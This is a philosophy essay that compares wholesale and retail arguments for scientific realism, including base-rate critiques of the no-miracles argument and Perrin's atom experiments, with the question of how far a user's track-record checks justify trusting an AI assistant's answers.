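# Wholesale and retail arguments for scientific realism, and whether to trust AI claim by claim

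## Wholesale and retail arguments, and the question about AI

Scientific realism is the view that we have good reason to believe our well-supported scientific theories, including what they imply about things nobody can observe. Philosophers have mostly argued about it as a question about science in general. Some think this is too broad, and that useful arguments concern one theory or one kind of entity at a time, such as atoms or neutrinos. People who use AI systems face a similar choice. They can reach a single verdict on a system and apply it to every answer, or judge it separately for each subject or even each answer.

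### Realism and the two main arguments about it

Philosophers in this debate call something observable if a person could perceive it with unaided senses in good conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* gives planets and platypuses as examples of observable things, and proteins and protons as examples of unobservable ones. A realist holds that the world science investigates exists independently of our minds, that claims about it are literally true or false, and that our best theories give us knowledge of it, including its unobservable parts. Traditional instrumentalists don't read claims about unobservable things literally. They treat a theory of electrons as a tool for predicting observations, and think the word "electron" has no meaning by itself. Constructive empiricism, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980, is the view that statements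 about electrons are true or false, but that we should believe only what a theory implies about observable things and stay agnostic about the rest. Realists usually limit their view to mature sciences, claim only approximate truth, and allow that some of today's best theories may turn out to be badly wrong.

The best-known case for realism is the no-miracles argument, according to which the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Putnam (1975) argues in *What Is "Realism"?* that anyone who denies that there are electrons, curved space-time or DNA molecules must leave unexplained why theories about them predict observations correctly. In the same period, he called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", and Bastianelli shows in *Putnam's no Miracles Argument* that he still held this view decades later.

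The standard case against realism is the pessimistic induction: many successful past theories proved false, so present ones probably will too. Its usual source is Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), which lists theories that worked well in their day but whose central terms, as far as we can now tell, refer to nothing. The list includes phlogiston in chemistry, caloric in the theory of heat, the optical aether, and the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy. Laudan guessed, without counting, that one could find half a dozen such theories for every highly successful past theory whose central terms do refer to something.

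### Wholesale and retail

Both arguments are meant to support conclusions about all or most of the theories of mature science, or the entities that those theories posit. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, call such arguments wholesale. An argument about whether mature science is generally true is one example. A retail argument concerns a particular theory, entity or claim, such as the claim that neutrinos exist, and rests on evidence specific to it.

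Their other example, atoms, makes the contrast clearer because the same experiments can serve either kind of argument. Someone asked whether atoms exist could describe Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny particles suspended in a fluid), Einstein and Smoluchowski's theory of it, and Jean Perrin's experiments of 1908. Or they could mention all of this only to establish that atomic theory belongs to a mature science, and add that what mature sciences posit generally exists. The second reply doesn't depend on the details of Perrin's work, since any respected experiment in any other mature field would have done as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of Perrin by the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who concluded that a compelling argument for the reality of an entity has to come from the empirical evidence about that entity, even if one grants the realist some favorable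 general assumptions.

In some exchanges in the realism debate, the two sides disagree because one is discussing theories as a group and the other is discussing a particular theory. Van Fraassen answered the no-miracles argument with an analogy to evolution, arguing that surviving theories succeed because scientists discard the ones that fail. This may well explain the success of current theories as a group, but it doesn't explain why a particular theory predicts as well as it does. That explanation could depend on the details of the theory, including its description of unobservable things.

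Magnus and Callender recommend giving up the wholesale debate because both global arguments need a figure for how common true theories are to begin with, and nobody has one. They expect retail arguments to give mixed results. For example, they think there may be good reasons to be a realist about neutrinos and an anti-realist about top quarks. They consider this rational because they take rationality to be fitting one's opinion to the particular evidence.

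However, an argument about a single case is not always a retail argument. Arthur Fine, a philosopher who rejects both realism and anti-realism, complained that realists pick the case where their position looks best and then hint that the same could be done everywhere else. Magnus and Callender agree that this is a cheat and call the result an ersatz retail argument. To generalize from Perrin's atoms to all of science, a realist has to show that the case is typical, which is a wholesale claim.

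Magnus and Callender also concede that the distinction is one of degree. Some claims are broader than the claim that neutrinos exist but narrower than the claim that mature science is true, such as claims about particle physics or about all entities that several independent instruments detect. Localists, who want to argue for realism discipline by discipline or more narrowly still, work somewhere in this range. A referee raised the related worry that whatever features of the evidence made it reasonable to believe in atoms should make belief reasonable wherever else they occur, so every good retail argument seems to contain a wholesale one. Magnus and Callender accept that this is possible, but they doubt that the features would be simple or natural enough to be useful, given how complicated the historical episodes are. Their reply seems fair, but retail arguments still rely on general standards,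 for example that agreement between independent measurements is good evidence. Someone who argues case by case can claim that the particular evidence provides most of the support for a conclusion, but not all of it.

### The user and her assistant

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm has used the same AI assistant for a year. She has checked its arithmetic against her own spreadsheets several hundred times, and she has run the code it writes and checked the results. She has found very few mistakes. One night she asks whether she can safely take a certain painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets, and the assistant answers yes. She has no medical training and must decide before she can reach anyone who does. How much should her earlier checks count toward trusting this answer?

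How much her checks count depends on how wide a verdict they support. Source-level trust is trust in everything a system says. If her checks justify that, she can take the painkiller on the same grounds on which she accepts a column of figures. Domain-level trust covers what the system says on one subject. Here she has an excellent record for arithmetic, a good one for code and none for medicine. Claim-level trust applies to one statement, in this case the one about these two drugs, and requires some reason to think that this answer is right. Distrust has the same three levels. A man who catches his assistant inventing a legal case and never again believes anything it says has reached a source-level verdict on much less evidence than she has.

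A separate distinction is between first-order and track-record evidence. First-order evidence bears directly on a claim. For the painkiller, it would be a trial in which patients took both drugs, or an account of how each acts on the kidneys. For a sum, it is the result of doing the sum again. Track-record evidence is about how often a source or method has been right before. Her several hundred checks were first-order evidence about the sums and programs she checked, but they are at most track-record evidence for the question about the painkiller.

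Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, and suggests that their track records may be the best evidence she can get. He then raises the difficulty that she would need to know the subject already to judge their past answers. His solution is that a statement can be beyond her at one time and within her reach at another. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Somebody who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have a way of knowing that others lack, and the layperson can recognise this without learning any astronomy. Similarly, she cannot name the right repair or treatment in advance, but she can often see that it worked.

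When the question is whether to trust an AI, a claim is checkable if the user, or someone she can rely on, can establish independently of the system whether it is true. So whether a claim is checkable depends on who is asking and when. The user can't check the answer about the painkiller at midnight, but she may be able to at nine in the morning, when the pharmacy opens.

Goldman's argument does not quite cover the bookkeeper's case. He defines expertise by domain. An expert has a large stock of true beliefs about the domain and the skill to apply them to new questions, and the record that supports trust in an astronomer is a record in astronomy. The bookkeeper has a record in one domain and needs one in another. Magnus, who co-wrote the retail proposal, has since examined this step in *On trusting chatbots*. He describes a habit most of us have with a new source: we test it on the part of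 a topic we know, and if it does well we believe it on the part we don't. (He calls this "calibration", a word that in work on AI more often means the match between stated confidence and frequency of being right.) He argues that the habit makes sense with an ordinary source, because it would be a coincidence if the source stopped being reliable exactly where our own knowledge ends, but he thinks the inference fails with a chatbot.

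His evidence is an exchange with ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. The chatbot gave pretty good answers about the argument from inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then bad ones about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a closely related idea whose name appears in only a handful of papers. One example from a system that old is weak support for a claim about chatbots in general, and it cannot show how often current systems fail this way. But it does reveal a problem that the bookkeeper's case hides. Both topics belong to the same small area of philosophy, so if such failures were common, the record would mislead her within a subject as well as across subjects. That would undermine domain-level trust as well as source-level trust.

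The level of trust and the kind of evidence can vary independently to some extent. Track-record evidence can be narrow. If someone had marked a thousand of the assistant's answers about drug interactions, the score would be a track record that bears closely on her question. First-order evidence can reach her through the assistant itself. If it sets out its reasons and she can judge both the premises and the step to the conclusion, she has what Goldman calls direct justification, and the source of the argument no longer matters much. If she cannot judge them and is merely impressed by how coherent the case is, she is indirectly inferring the assistant's competence from its performance.

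### Where the analogy is loose

The realist and the bookkeeper make similar inferences. The realist goes from a theory's success with what we can observe to its truth about what we cannot, and the bookkeeper goes from answers she has checked to one she hasn't. But a theory's claims concern one subject and are logically connected. A failed prediction about heat counts against caloric because the prediction was derived from the theory's account of caloric. A general AI system answers questions on many subjects, and its long division has no such logical connection to its pharmacology. The closest counterpart to a theory may be the system's answers on one subject, with the whole system as the counterpart to science. Even this comparison is poor, because separate communities with separate instruments produced chemistry and geology, whereas one trained model produces the system's answers on both.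 That common origin might give judgments about the whole system a basis that wholesale arguments about science lack, if whatever makes the model reliable or unreliable on one subject also affects its answers on the others. Whether it does is an empirical question.

The line between the checked and the unchecked is also different for AI than for science. Human senses fix what counts as observable, so a proton will not become observable next week, but many of an assistant's answers do become checkable, and people can mark them in bulk. Magnus and Callender point out that nothing similar happens with theories, because a true theory never produces a further sign that would settle whether it is true. On the other hand, a theory stays the same long enough to build a track record. Magnus calls chatbots moving targets, since their developers may alter them between conversations and their answers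 vary with the wording of the question. The bookkeeper's year of checks may therefore cover several different systems with the same name.

A retail approach is also less practical for users of AI than for physicists. A physicist who believes in atoms because of Perrin's experiments loses nothing by ignoring the general reputation of science. The bookkeeper asked the assistant because she had no first-order evidence of her own, and if she must collect it before believing the answer, it is hard to see why she asked. Magnus makes this point about comparing a chatbot with more traditional sources, asking why one would consult the chatbot at all if one is going to consult those anyway. There is a good reply for some tasks, since running a program is much quicker than writing it, but not for the midnight question about the painkiller.

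## The probability argument against judging science as a whole

Magnus and Callender find that both global arguments lack a base rate, which is the share of true theories in the group from which a case comes. Their reasoning uses only elementary probability and builds on two earlier criticisms. Colin Howson had argued that the no-miracles argument ignores the base rate, and he later defended this criticism against an attempt to rescue the argument in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument* (Howson 2013). Lewis (2001) had criticized the pessimistic induction on similar grounds in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*. Magnus and Callender noticed that neither critic had applied the point to both arguments.

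### The missing number

Magnus and Callender start by putting numbers on the no-miracles argument. Suppose that a true theory has a .95 chance of succeeding, a false one has only a .05 chance, and a current theory, true or not, has a .9 chance. Then a successful current theory has a .997 chance of being true.

The .9 does more work here than it seems to. If false theories rarely succeed, then nine theories in ten can succeed only if most theories are true. One can work out how many from the three figures:

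base rate = (overall success rate − success rate of false theories) ÷ (success rate of true theories − success rate of false theories)

This gives (.9 − .05) ÷ (.95 − .05), or about .94. Out of 1,000 theories, about 944 are true. About 897 of the true theories succeed, as do about 3 of the 56 false ones. Success therefore raises the probability that a theory is true from .94 to .997, but no anti-realist would have granted a starting probability of .94.

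Magnus and Callender explain the mistake with a medical test. The test always detects a certain disease, but it is also positive for 5% of healthy people. If one person in a thousand has the disease, a thousand tests should produce about 51 positive results, 50 of them from healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 2% chance of being ill. Dyck reports in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* (2023) that the most common answer in psychological studies of a similar problem is 95%. That would be correct only if half the population were ill.

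The table below keeps the success rates of true and false theories at .95 and .05 and changes only the base rate.

| True theories among all theories | Successful theories among all theories | True theories among successful ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |
| 0.87% | 5.8% | 14% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 94.4% | 90% | 99.7% |

Success is equally strong evidence of truth in every row, but the probability that a successful theory is true ranges from 2% to nearly 100%.

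Whether a realist could justify the .9 by measuring the overall success rate depends on which theories the realist counts. Magnus and Callender think nobody could list, or even fairly sample, every theory that scientists ever considered in the mature sciences. Counting only the theories that scientists in those fields now accept would be easy, but scientists chose those theories largely because they were successful. Nearly all of them would be successful whether true or false, so the .05 would be wrong for this group and success would no longer distinguish the true ones.

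### The dilemma, and the same gap on the other side

The realist therefore faces a dilemma. If we can find out roughly what share of current theories is true, we must already have some independent reason to think a given theory likely to be true, and the no-miracles argument is superfluous. If we cannot, the argument has to assume that a good share of theories is true, which begs the question against the anti-realist.

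A theory's success should still raise our confidence in it, just as a positive result in the medical case raises the chance of illness from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 51. A doctor who quarantines only the 51 people who test positive has done something useful. But realists claim that our best theories are probably true, and if a theory's probability starts very low, success may not raise it that far.

The pessimistic induction has the same gap. If Laudan's guess of six to one is right, only about 14% of successful past theories were true. That could be because success is a poor guide to truth, but Lewis objects that true theories may instead have been rare in the past. In the second row of the table, the base rate is just under 1%, and Laudan's ratio appears even though only one false theory in twenty succeeds. A realist can then accept Laudan's history and add that scientific methods have improved,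 so that true theories are more common now. The anti-realist has to assume that the share of true theories has stayed about the same. Magnus and Callender see no neutral way to settle who is right, since that would require knowing which theories are true.

They think this explains why the debate feels futile. Anti-realists look for more theories that were successful but false. Realists respond with a stricter standard for success, such as requiring that a theory predicted something new, so that fewer false theories qualify. Neither approach establishes the base rate, and a determined realist can always pick a base rate that fits the historical cases.

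Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, objects that Lewis's defence of the realist relies on an ill-defined group, past theories that were both false and unsuccessful. The defence needs there to be many of these, but it is unclear whether to count only the proposals of eminent scientists or everything that reached a journal. Suppose that 60 false theories were successful. If historians recognise 600 false theories, then 10% of false theories succeed, and if they find 5,400 more failures in old journals, the figure drops to 1%, even though the relation between success and truth has not changed. I think this is a serious problem for Lewis, and just as serious for any realist who wants to calculate how reliably success indicates truth across all of science.

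Saatsi also discusses an argument by the philosopher Marc Lange. Suppose you join a company board of ten members and learn that its membership has changed 240 times in ten years. This doesn't show that most of the board will be gone within a year, because nine members may have served throughout while all 240 changes involved the seat you have just taken. Likewise, a long list of discarded theories might come mostly from a few unstable fields. Saatsi replies that Laudan's argument is aimed at the inference from success to truth, not at predicting how often theories will be replaced, and that if success is our only reason to believe a theory, we have no more reason to believe a successful theory in a stable field than one in any other field. This seems right about the no-miracles argument, which relies only on success. But someone who also knows a theory's field and that field's track record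 need not treat all successful theories alike.

### Why narrower arguments can do better

Magnus and Callender think good retail arguments avoid the base-rate problem, many of them because they are not statistical. If a doctor can see the pathogen under a microscope, she doesn't need to know how common the disease is. Similarly, the argument for atoms relied on evidence about atoms themselves, such as Perrin's experiments, rather than on how often atomic theories turn out to be true. Other retail arguments need base rates, but scientists can find them independently. For example, physicists used well-tested theories of other particles to estimate how often background events would look like a W particle.

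One might object that retail arguments need prior probabilities too. The Bayesian view treats probabilities as degrees of belief that we revise as evidence comes in, so we need a prior for atoms just as much as for mature science. Magnus and Callender accept this, but reply that realists and anti-realists could agree on a plausible range of priors for a particular hypothesis before the evidence arrives. They cannot imagine an agreed range when the whole dispute depends on the prior.

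A particular hypothesis also often faces more than one test. Suppose one starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each test has the .95 and .05 chances used above. Its probability rises to about 2% after it passes one test, 27% after two, and 87% after three. This assumes that the tests do not share a source of error, and a lower starting probability would take more tests to overcome. But people who start with very different probabilities can end up agreeing about the hypothesis without any view about science in general.

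The theories that supply a base rate may rest on further base rates, which raises a worry about regress. Magnus and Callender see no particular reason to think the regress never ends. They say that if it extends widely enough, the complaint becomes general scepticism, which would affect every position in the debate.

Magnus and Callender's probability argument does not refute every wholesale argument. Some anti-realists argue from underdetermination, the claim that every theory has rivals that fit the same observations equally well. This claim covers all theories, so it involves no sampling or base rate. Magnus and Callender answer it with another dilemma. If underdetermination is strong enough to apply whatever the details, it also threatens predictions about observable things, which the anti-realist wanted to keep. If it is weaker, we have to look at each case. For instance, some rival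 versions of quantum physics may fit the same evidence and still agree on much of what exists. Magnus and Callender admit that they treat this argument briefly, so their general case against wholesale arguments is less secure than their case against the two main ones.

### Which theories is the argument about?

The medical comparison assumes that we pick a theory at random, like testing a stranger from the street. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, denies that realists do this. In her example, which the philosopher Michael Devitt quotes, a doctor orders the test because the patient already has symptoms, so the rate of disease in the whole population is the wrong starting point. Scientists don't test theories at random either.

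This is a fair correction to the comparison, but we still need to know how common the disease is among the referred patients, not just that they are more likely than other people to have it. Suppose they are fifty times as likely. If the disease affects one person in a thousand, 5% of the referred patients have it, and a positive result means a 51% chance of illness. If it affects one in a hundred thousand, a positive result still means only about a 1% chance.

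Henderson distinguishes a local form of the no-miracles argument from a global one, and uses the global form to support the local one. In *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, Nyström (2025) describes the idea as taking the high success rate of science as evidence that scientists tend to select approximately true theories. Nyström agrees with Dyck that this does not constrain the probability of any particular theory. Even if the approach worked, the argument about a single theory would rest on a claim about science as a whole, so it would not be the kind of retail argument that Magnus and Callender recommend.

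Devitt, in *The "No-Miracles Argument" Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy*, instead restricts the argument to well-established theories, which have passed thorough testing and become part of the scientific consensus. He says realists defend only these, not speculative theories or ones that scientists use only as tools. He compares well-established theories to chefs at restaurants with three Michelin stars. Someone might argue that the best explanation of these chefs' success is that most of them trained at certain leading schools. The fact that few chefs in general trained there would not be an objection, because the argument is only about the three-star chefs.

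Magnus and Callender called this kind of restriction a biased sample. Devitt replies that looking only at the theories one's claim is about can't be biased. I think he is right that the realist need not be committing the fallacy. But he also accepts that every well-established theory is successful, whether true or false, since otherwise it would not be well established. In that case, success cannot help us tell which of them are true. Devitt says that the share of true theories in this group is the realist's conclusion, not something the realist neglects, and he concedes that the conclusion needs support it hasn't received. (He thinks the no-miracles argument is weak for other reasons.) We could check the chefs' résumés, but we have no similar way to check the theories.

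Devitt's restriction is also partly retail. He mentions that atomic theory was not well established in the nineteenth century and became so after the work of Einstein and Perrin. Evidence about atoms put it on the list of well-established theories, and it is unclear how much an argument about the list as a whole can add to that evidence.

A conference abstract with nearly the same title as Devitt's paper, *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022), gives a different defence. It argues that people commit this fallacy only if they ignore a base rate they have access to, and that nobody has access to the base rate in the case of realism. That may be correct about the word "fallacy", but a doctor who has no idea how common a disease is still can't tell a patient that he is probably ill, even though she hasn't ignored anything.

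The realist Stathis Psillos tried to show that we may sometimes ignore base rates even when we have them. He used a problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a witness to an accident at night says that the taxi was blue. She identifies colours correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the city's taxis are green, so the chance that the taxi was blue is only 41%. Psillos points out that if many such accidents came to court and judges went by the probabilities alone, the green company would lose every case, although its taxis caused only 59% of the accidents. This would be unfair, and he suggests that scientists would be similarly unfair to their theories if they rejected every successful one because of a low base rate.

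Dyck answers that trusting the witness every time would be equally unfair to the blue company, which would then lose every case despite causing fewer than half of the accidents. Neither company should lose on this evidence, so the analogy gives the realist no reason to call a theory true. He also doubts that fairness bears on whether a theory is true. The example does illustrate a problem with relying on a group rate, though. If a court has only the same figures in every case, it will reach the same verdict in every case. To do better, the court would need evidence about the particular accident, such as paint on a bumper.

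Many realists would rather leave probabilities out. They take a miracle to be something unexplained, not something improbable, and say we should believe that our best theories are true because their truth best explains their success. Magnus and Callender reply that anti-realists doubt this kind of inference, so the argument persuades only those who already accept it. Dyck adds that realists must also explain Laudan's successful but false theories. If they insist that only truth explains success, they can no longer say, as a realist who thinks in probabilities can, that a few false theories got lucky in a period when true ones were rare.

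### Counting successes within a field

The most promising reply tries to estimate the base rate. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann start from how often theories in a research field succeed, whereas others start from the success of one theory. They find what fraction of the field's tested theories made successful predictions and treat that fraction as the chance that the next theory will succeed. They can then derive a base rate from the fraction by making assumptions about how often true and false theories succeed.

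Suppose that in some field true theories succeed with probability .9 and false ones with probability .1, and that 30% of all the theories tested have succeeded. The formula used earlier gives a base rate of (.3 − .1) ÷ (.9 − .1), or .25. Of 1,000 theories, 250 are true and 225 of these succeed, while 75 of the 750 false ones succeed. The probability that a successful theory is true is therefore 225 ÷ 300, or .75. The overall success rate doesn't have to be high, because, as Dyck reports, Dawid and Hartmann show that a successful theory is more likely true than false whenever that rate is more than twice the success rate of false theories.

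This is the same calculation that Magnus and Callender began with, except that the overall success rate now has to be measured. It offers a way out of their dilemma, because the realist doesn't need to assume the base rate or know it beforehand. However, the result depends heavily on how often false theories succeed. If that rate is .2 instead of .1, the base rate in the example falls to .14 and the final probability to .43. Dyck thinks there is good reason to expect false theories to succeed more often here, since the count includes only theories that scientists thought worth testing after throwing out the clearly bad ones.

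The result also depends heavily on which theories we count together. Imagine that the 1,000 theories come from two fields of equal size. Half of the theories in the first field succeed, and a tenth of those in the second do. The overall rate is still 30%, so the combined calculation gives every successful theory a .75 chance of being true. Calculated separately, a successful theory in the first field has a .9 chance, and one in the second has no chance, because false theories alone would produce that many successes. The combined figure is correct as an average but far too high for the second field.

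The frequency argument therefore falls between wholesale and retail. A success rate in optics supports conclusions about theories in optics, and someone has to decide what counts as optics. Every theory in the field then gets the same starting probability, regardless of the evidence for that particular theory. Some philosophers have extended the argument to AI systems, which also requires choosing what to count together.

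Nyström defends the argument against two objections by the philosopher Florian Boge. The first is that a new theory may not share the success of earlier ones just because it concerns the same subject. If a few weather forecasters in ancient Greece had done fairly well, would we expect the same from a new one about whom we knew nothing else? Nyström answers that if we really know nothing else, we should treat the new forecaster as a random member of the group. Anyone who expects her to do worse has to say what makes her different. This is a good answer, but it limits the argument, since scientists usually know a lot about a new theory besides its subject, and the field's success rate is most useful before they have looked at those details.

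Boge's second objection concerns fields in which many theories contradict one another. If the theories fall into ten mutually incompatible groups, only one group can contain true theories. Boge infers that a given theory has at most a one-in-ten chance of being true, which conflicts with the example's base rate of .25. Nyström accepts the mathematics and says that we should then give up the assumption that false theories rarely succeed. In the example, the success rate of false theories would have to be at least .23, and a successful theory would have at most a .3 chance of being true. Nyström thinks the argument is still valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises, but he doesn't claim that the premises are true in any particular field.

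It is unclear whether anyone can do the counting. Dyck's example is the wave theory of light in the nineteenth century. Cornelis Menke has argued that because this theory succeeded repeatedly while its rivals did not succeed at all, the base rate among optical theories of the time was high enough for the no-miracles argument to work there. But Laudan counts the same theory as false, because it required an optical aether. The records are also incomplete, and the gaps are not random. Dyck still thinks estimating these rates may be the best option, though nobody has shown how to do it in a way that would convince most people. Nyström is a little more hopeful, because a realist needs only a rough range.

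Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, adds a different kind of evidence about a field, the stability of its theories. He asks whether a theory is empirically adequate, meaning right about everything observable, which is a weaker claim than the realist's claim that it is true. He reasons that if scientists had many satisfactory alternatives to a successful theory, they would probably have replaced it or found a serious rival within a few decades. If they haven't, there are probably few alternatives. In his model, a chance of just over 10% that no satisfactory alternative exists is enough to make the theory more likely than not to be adequate, even if inadequate theories often succeed.

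The 10% assumption is less modest than it sounds, because Sprenger also assumes that a theory is as likely to be adequate as each of its alternatives. Together these give the theory about a 26% chance of being adequate before its success or stability is considered, so a sceptic could still object to the starting point. Stability also supports a theory less if scientists are simply reluctant to abandon old theories. Sprenger concludes that the no-miracles argument may be strong for some theories and weak for others, depending on the discipline, and that we should read it as a retail argument.

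## What particular episodes in the history of science show

In 1900 a chemist could use atomic theory every day and still doubt that atoms existed. Maddy (2020), in *On the question of realism*, quotes a textbook in which Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the founders of physical chemistry, calls the atomic hypothesis an exceedingly useful aid but warns readers not to confuse the picture with reality. In 1901 the French physicist Jean Perrin described the choice between atoms and continuous matter as a question of taste, but by 1911 he was publishing a paper called "The reality of molecules". Both men changed their minds because of experiments on atoms and molecules, not because of a general view about science.

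### Perrin's case for atoms

Nineteenth-century chemists could work out the relative weights of atoms, but not how much any atom actually weighed. Perrin (1926), in *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, pointed out that if every atom became a thousand times smaller, the laws and formulas of chemistry would stay the same. To find actual weights, physicists needed Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in 2 grams of hydrogen, 18 grams of water, or the corresponding amount of any other substance. Estimates from the behaviour of gases ranged from 4 to 12 × 10²³ and relied on rough assumptions, for example that molecules are spheres.

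Perrin found a better method in Brownian motion. Under a microscope, small particles in a liquid rise, sink, stop and start again without ever settling, and smaller particles move more. Robert Brown described this in 1827 and showed that the particles were not alive. Many physicists assumed that currents in the liquid pushed them around, as air currents push dust in a sunbeam.

Perrin (1910), in *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, credits the physicist Louis Georges Gouy with ruling out such causes in 1888. Gouy found the same motion at night in the country as by day near a busy street, so traffic vibrations were not responsible. The motion continued after the liquid had had time to reach an even temperature. Neighbouring particles moved independently, whereas a current would have carried them along together. Neither cutting the light to a thousandth of its strength nor changing its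 colour made any difference. Perrin himself argued from what happens when someone pours water into a tub. The motion breaks up into smaller and smaller movements until the water looks still. In a continuous liquid, he thought, this could go on without limit and the suspended particles would come to rest. Since they never do, the process must stop at some scale, as it would if the liquid consisted of separate molecules.

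This made molecules plausible, but it did not show how many there were. To count them, Perrin treated visible grains as very heavy molecules. Air gets thinner with height, halving in density about every 6 kilometres, and a gas of heavier molecules would thin out faster. He expected grains in water to thin out in the same way over a tiny distance. He used a centrifuge to sort grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, by size. In his most careful series, he counted 13,000 grains of nearly equal size at four heights, each 30 micrometres above the last. The counts were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. If the density fell by the same fraction at each step, the proportions would be 100, 48, 23 and 11.1.

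Avogadro's number, N, then follows from quantities he could measure:

N = R × T × ln(n₀ ÷ n) ÷ (w × h)

Here n₀ and n are the counts at a lower and a higher level, h is the distance between them, w is the weight of a grain minus its buoyancy, T is the absolute temperature and R is the gas constant. Perrin's grains had an effective weight of about 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons, and the count fell by a factor of about 2.03 with every 30 micrometres of height. At 20°C this gives roughly 7.1 × 10²³ for Avogadro's number, and Perrin reported 7.05 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³, so his figure was about 17% too high.

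One value from one method would not have settled much, but Perrin got similar values for Avogadro's number when he changed the size and material of the grains, the liquid and the temperature. He also tested formulas that Einstein had derived for how far a grain drifts and how much it rotates in a given time. Einstein had not expected anyone to be able to check the rotation formula, but Perrin did so by making unusually large grains with small bubbles inside, which he could use as markers. His Nobel lecture compares his results with those other physicists had obtained from quite different phenomena.

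| What physicists measured | Avogadro's number (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Thinning of grains with height, dilute mixture | 6.8 |
| Thinning of grains with height, concentrated mixture | 6.2 |
| Chance variations in the density of grains | 6.0 |
| Drift of grains | 6.4 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Cloudiness of fluids near their critical point | 7.5 |
| Blueness of the sky | 6.5 |
| Light scattered sideways by gases | 6.5 |
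| Radiation from hot bodies | 6.4 |
| Electric charge on microscopic dust | 6.1 |
| Radioactivity | 6.2 to 7.0 |

Philosophers usually say that this agreement would be an incredible coincidence if there were no molecules. *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* calls this the "blunt rationale" and objects that philosophers rarely take the analysis further. An obvious question is how independent the methods were. The first five all assume that a visible grain behaves like a large molecule, which Perrin admitted nobody could assert without hesitation. But the measurements of radioactivity and electric charge don't use that assumption, so an error in it could not explain why they agree with the others.

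Most opponents of atomism came to accept atoms. Magnus and Callender mention Max Planck, whom they call its most forceful opponent. Achinstein (2007), in *Atom's Empirical Eve*, says that Ostwald changed his mind because of experiments by both J. J. Thomson and Perrin. The physicist Pierre Duhem never accepted atoms. He regarded such unobservable entities as dubious metaphysics, so no measurement of Avogadro's number could persuade him.

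### The W particle

Magnus and Callender give the argument for the W particle, which physicists at CERN found in 1983, as an example of a retail argument that does use a base rate. The leading theory of the weak nuclear force required the particle and predicted what its traces would look like. Physicists saw collisions with the right mass and momentum and without the jets of other particles that many collisions produce. But other processes can occasionally produce a similar pattern.

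Suppose physicists record six such events. If they expect other processes to produce an average of 0.5 imitations in that amount of data, the chance of six or more imitations is about 1 in 70,000. If they expect an average of five, the chance is 38%, and the six events are hardly evidence.

Belief in the W particle depends on a good deal of other physics, because physicists estimate this background rate from separately tested theories of other particles. Someone who doubted all of those theories would have no reason to accept the rate.

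### What the experiments establish

Achinstein thinks Perrin's work provides an experimental argument for realism about molecules. Chen and Hricko, in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, describe its two steps. The first is to rule out other causes of an effect and conclude that the remaining one exists. The second is to show that the experimental results are very probable if that cause exists. Gouy's tests belong to the first step and the measurements of Avogadro's number to the second. Achinstein does not extend the conclusion to unobservable things in general, and he denies that any general empirical argument could justify doing so.

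Psillos puts similar reasoning in terms of probability. Let f be the chance of getting the observed value of Avogadro's number if there are no atoms, divided by the chance of getting it if there are. After the observation, the odds that atoms exist are the odds before it divided by f. If f is one in a thousand, a starting probability of 10% rises to 99%, but a starting probability of 0.1% rises only to 50%. Psillos therefore needs the premise that atoms were not very improbable to begin with, and he thinks the elimination of other causes supports it.

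An agnostic like van Fraassen could accept all the measurements and still believe only in the grains. Achinstein replies that we can vary the size of the bodies we see and find that size makes no difference to, for example, whether they have mass. We have no reason to think this pattern fails for bodies too small to see, so it would be arbitrary to trust inferences about bodies we could see but haven't, and reject inferences about molecules.

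Fitzpatrick, in *Doing Away with the No Miracles Argument*, thinks this reply is good but shows that the argument is not purely experimental. Perrin never considered van Fraassen's position, and the point about size is not specific to atoms. Present-day anti-realists accept scientists' data but dispute what we are entitled to believe on the basis of them, which is a philosophical question. Realists who follow what Fitzpatrick calls the local strategy defend one claim at a time, such as a claim about atoms, natural selection or the movement of continents. They start from the evidence that convinced scientists and add philosophical argument where an anti-realist objects. Unlike Magnus and Callender, Fitzpatrick doesn't think that the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction commit a base-rate fallacy. He still thinks realists should argue locally, because anti-realism is much easier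 to hold in the abstract than with Perrin's details in view.

In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, van Fraassen (2008) is not persuaded by the details of Perrin's work. He argues that physicists expect every quantity in a theory to be measurable, if necessary with the theory's own help, and expect different measurements to agree. Atomic theory had long fallen short. In its simplest form, for instance, it gave a ratio of 1.67 between two specific heats of a gas, where experiments gave 1.4. According to van Fraassen, Perrin supplied measurements that the theory lacked, which gave physicists good reason to develop it rather than its rivals but did not prove that molecules exist. Van Fraassen adds that Perrin's calculations treated molecules as perfectly hard, elastic spheres, a picture that physicists already had reason to reject.

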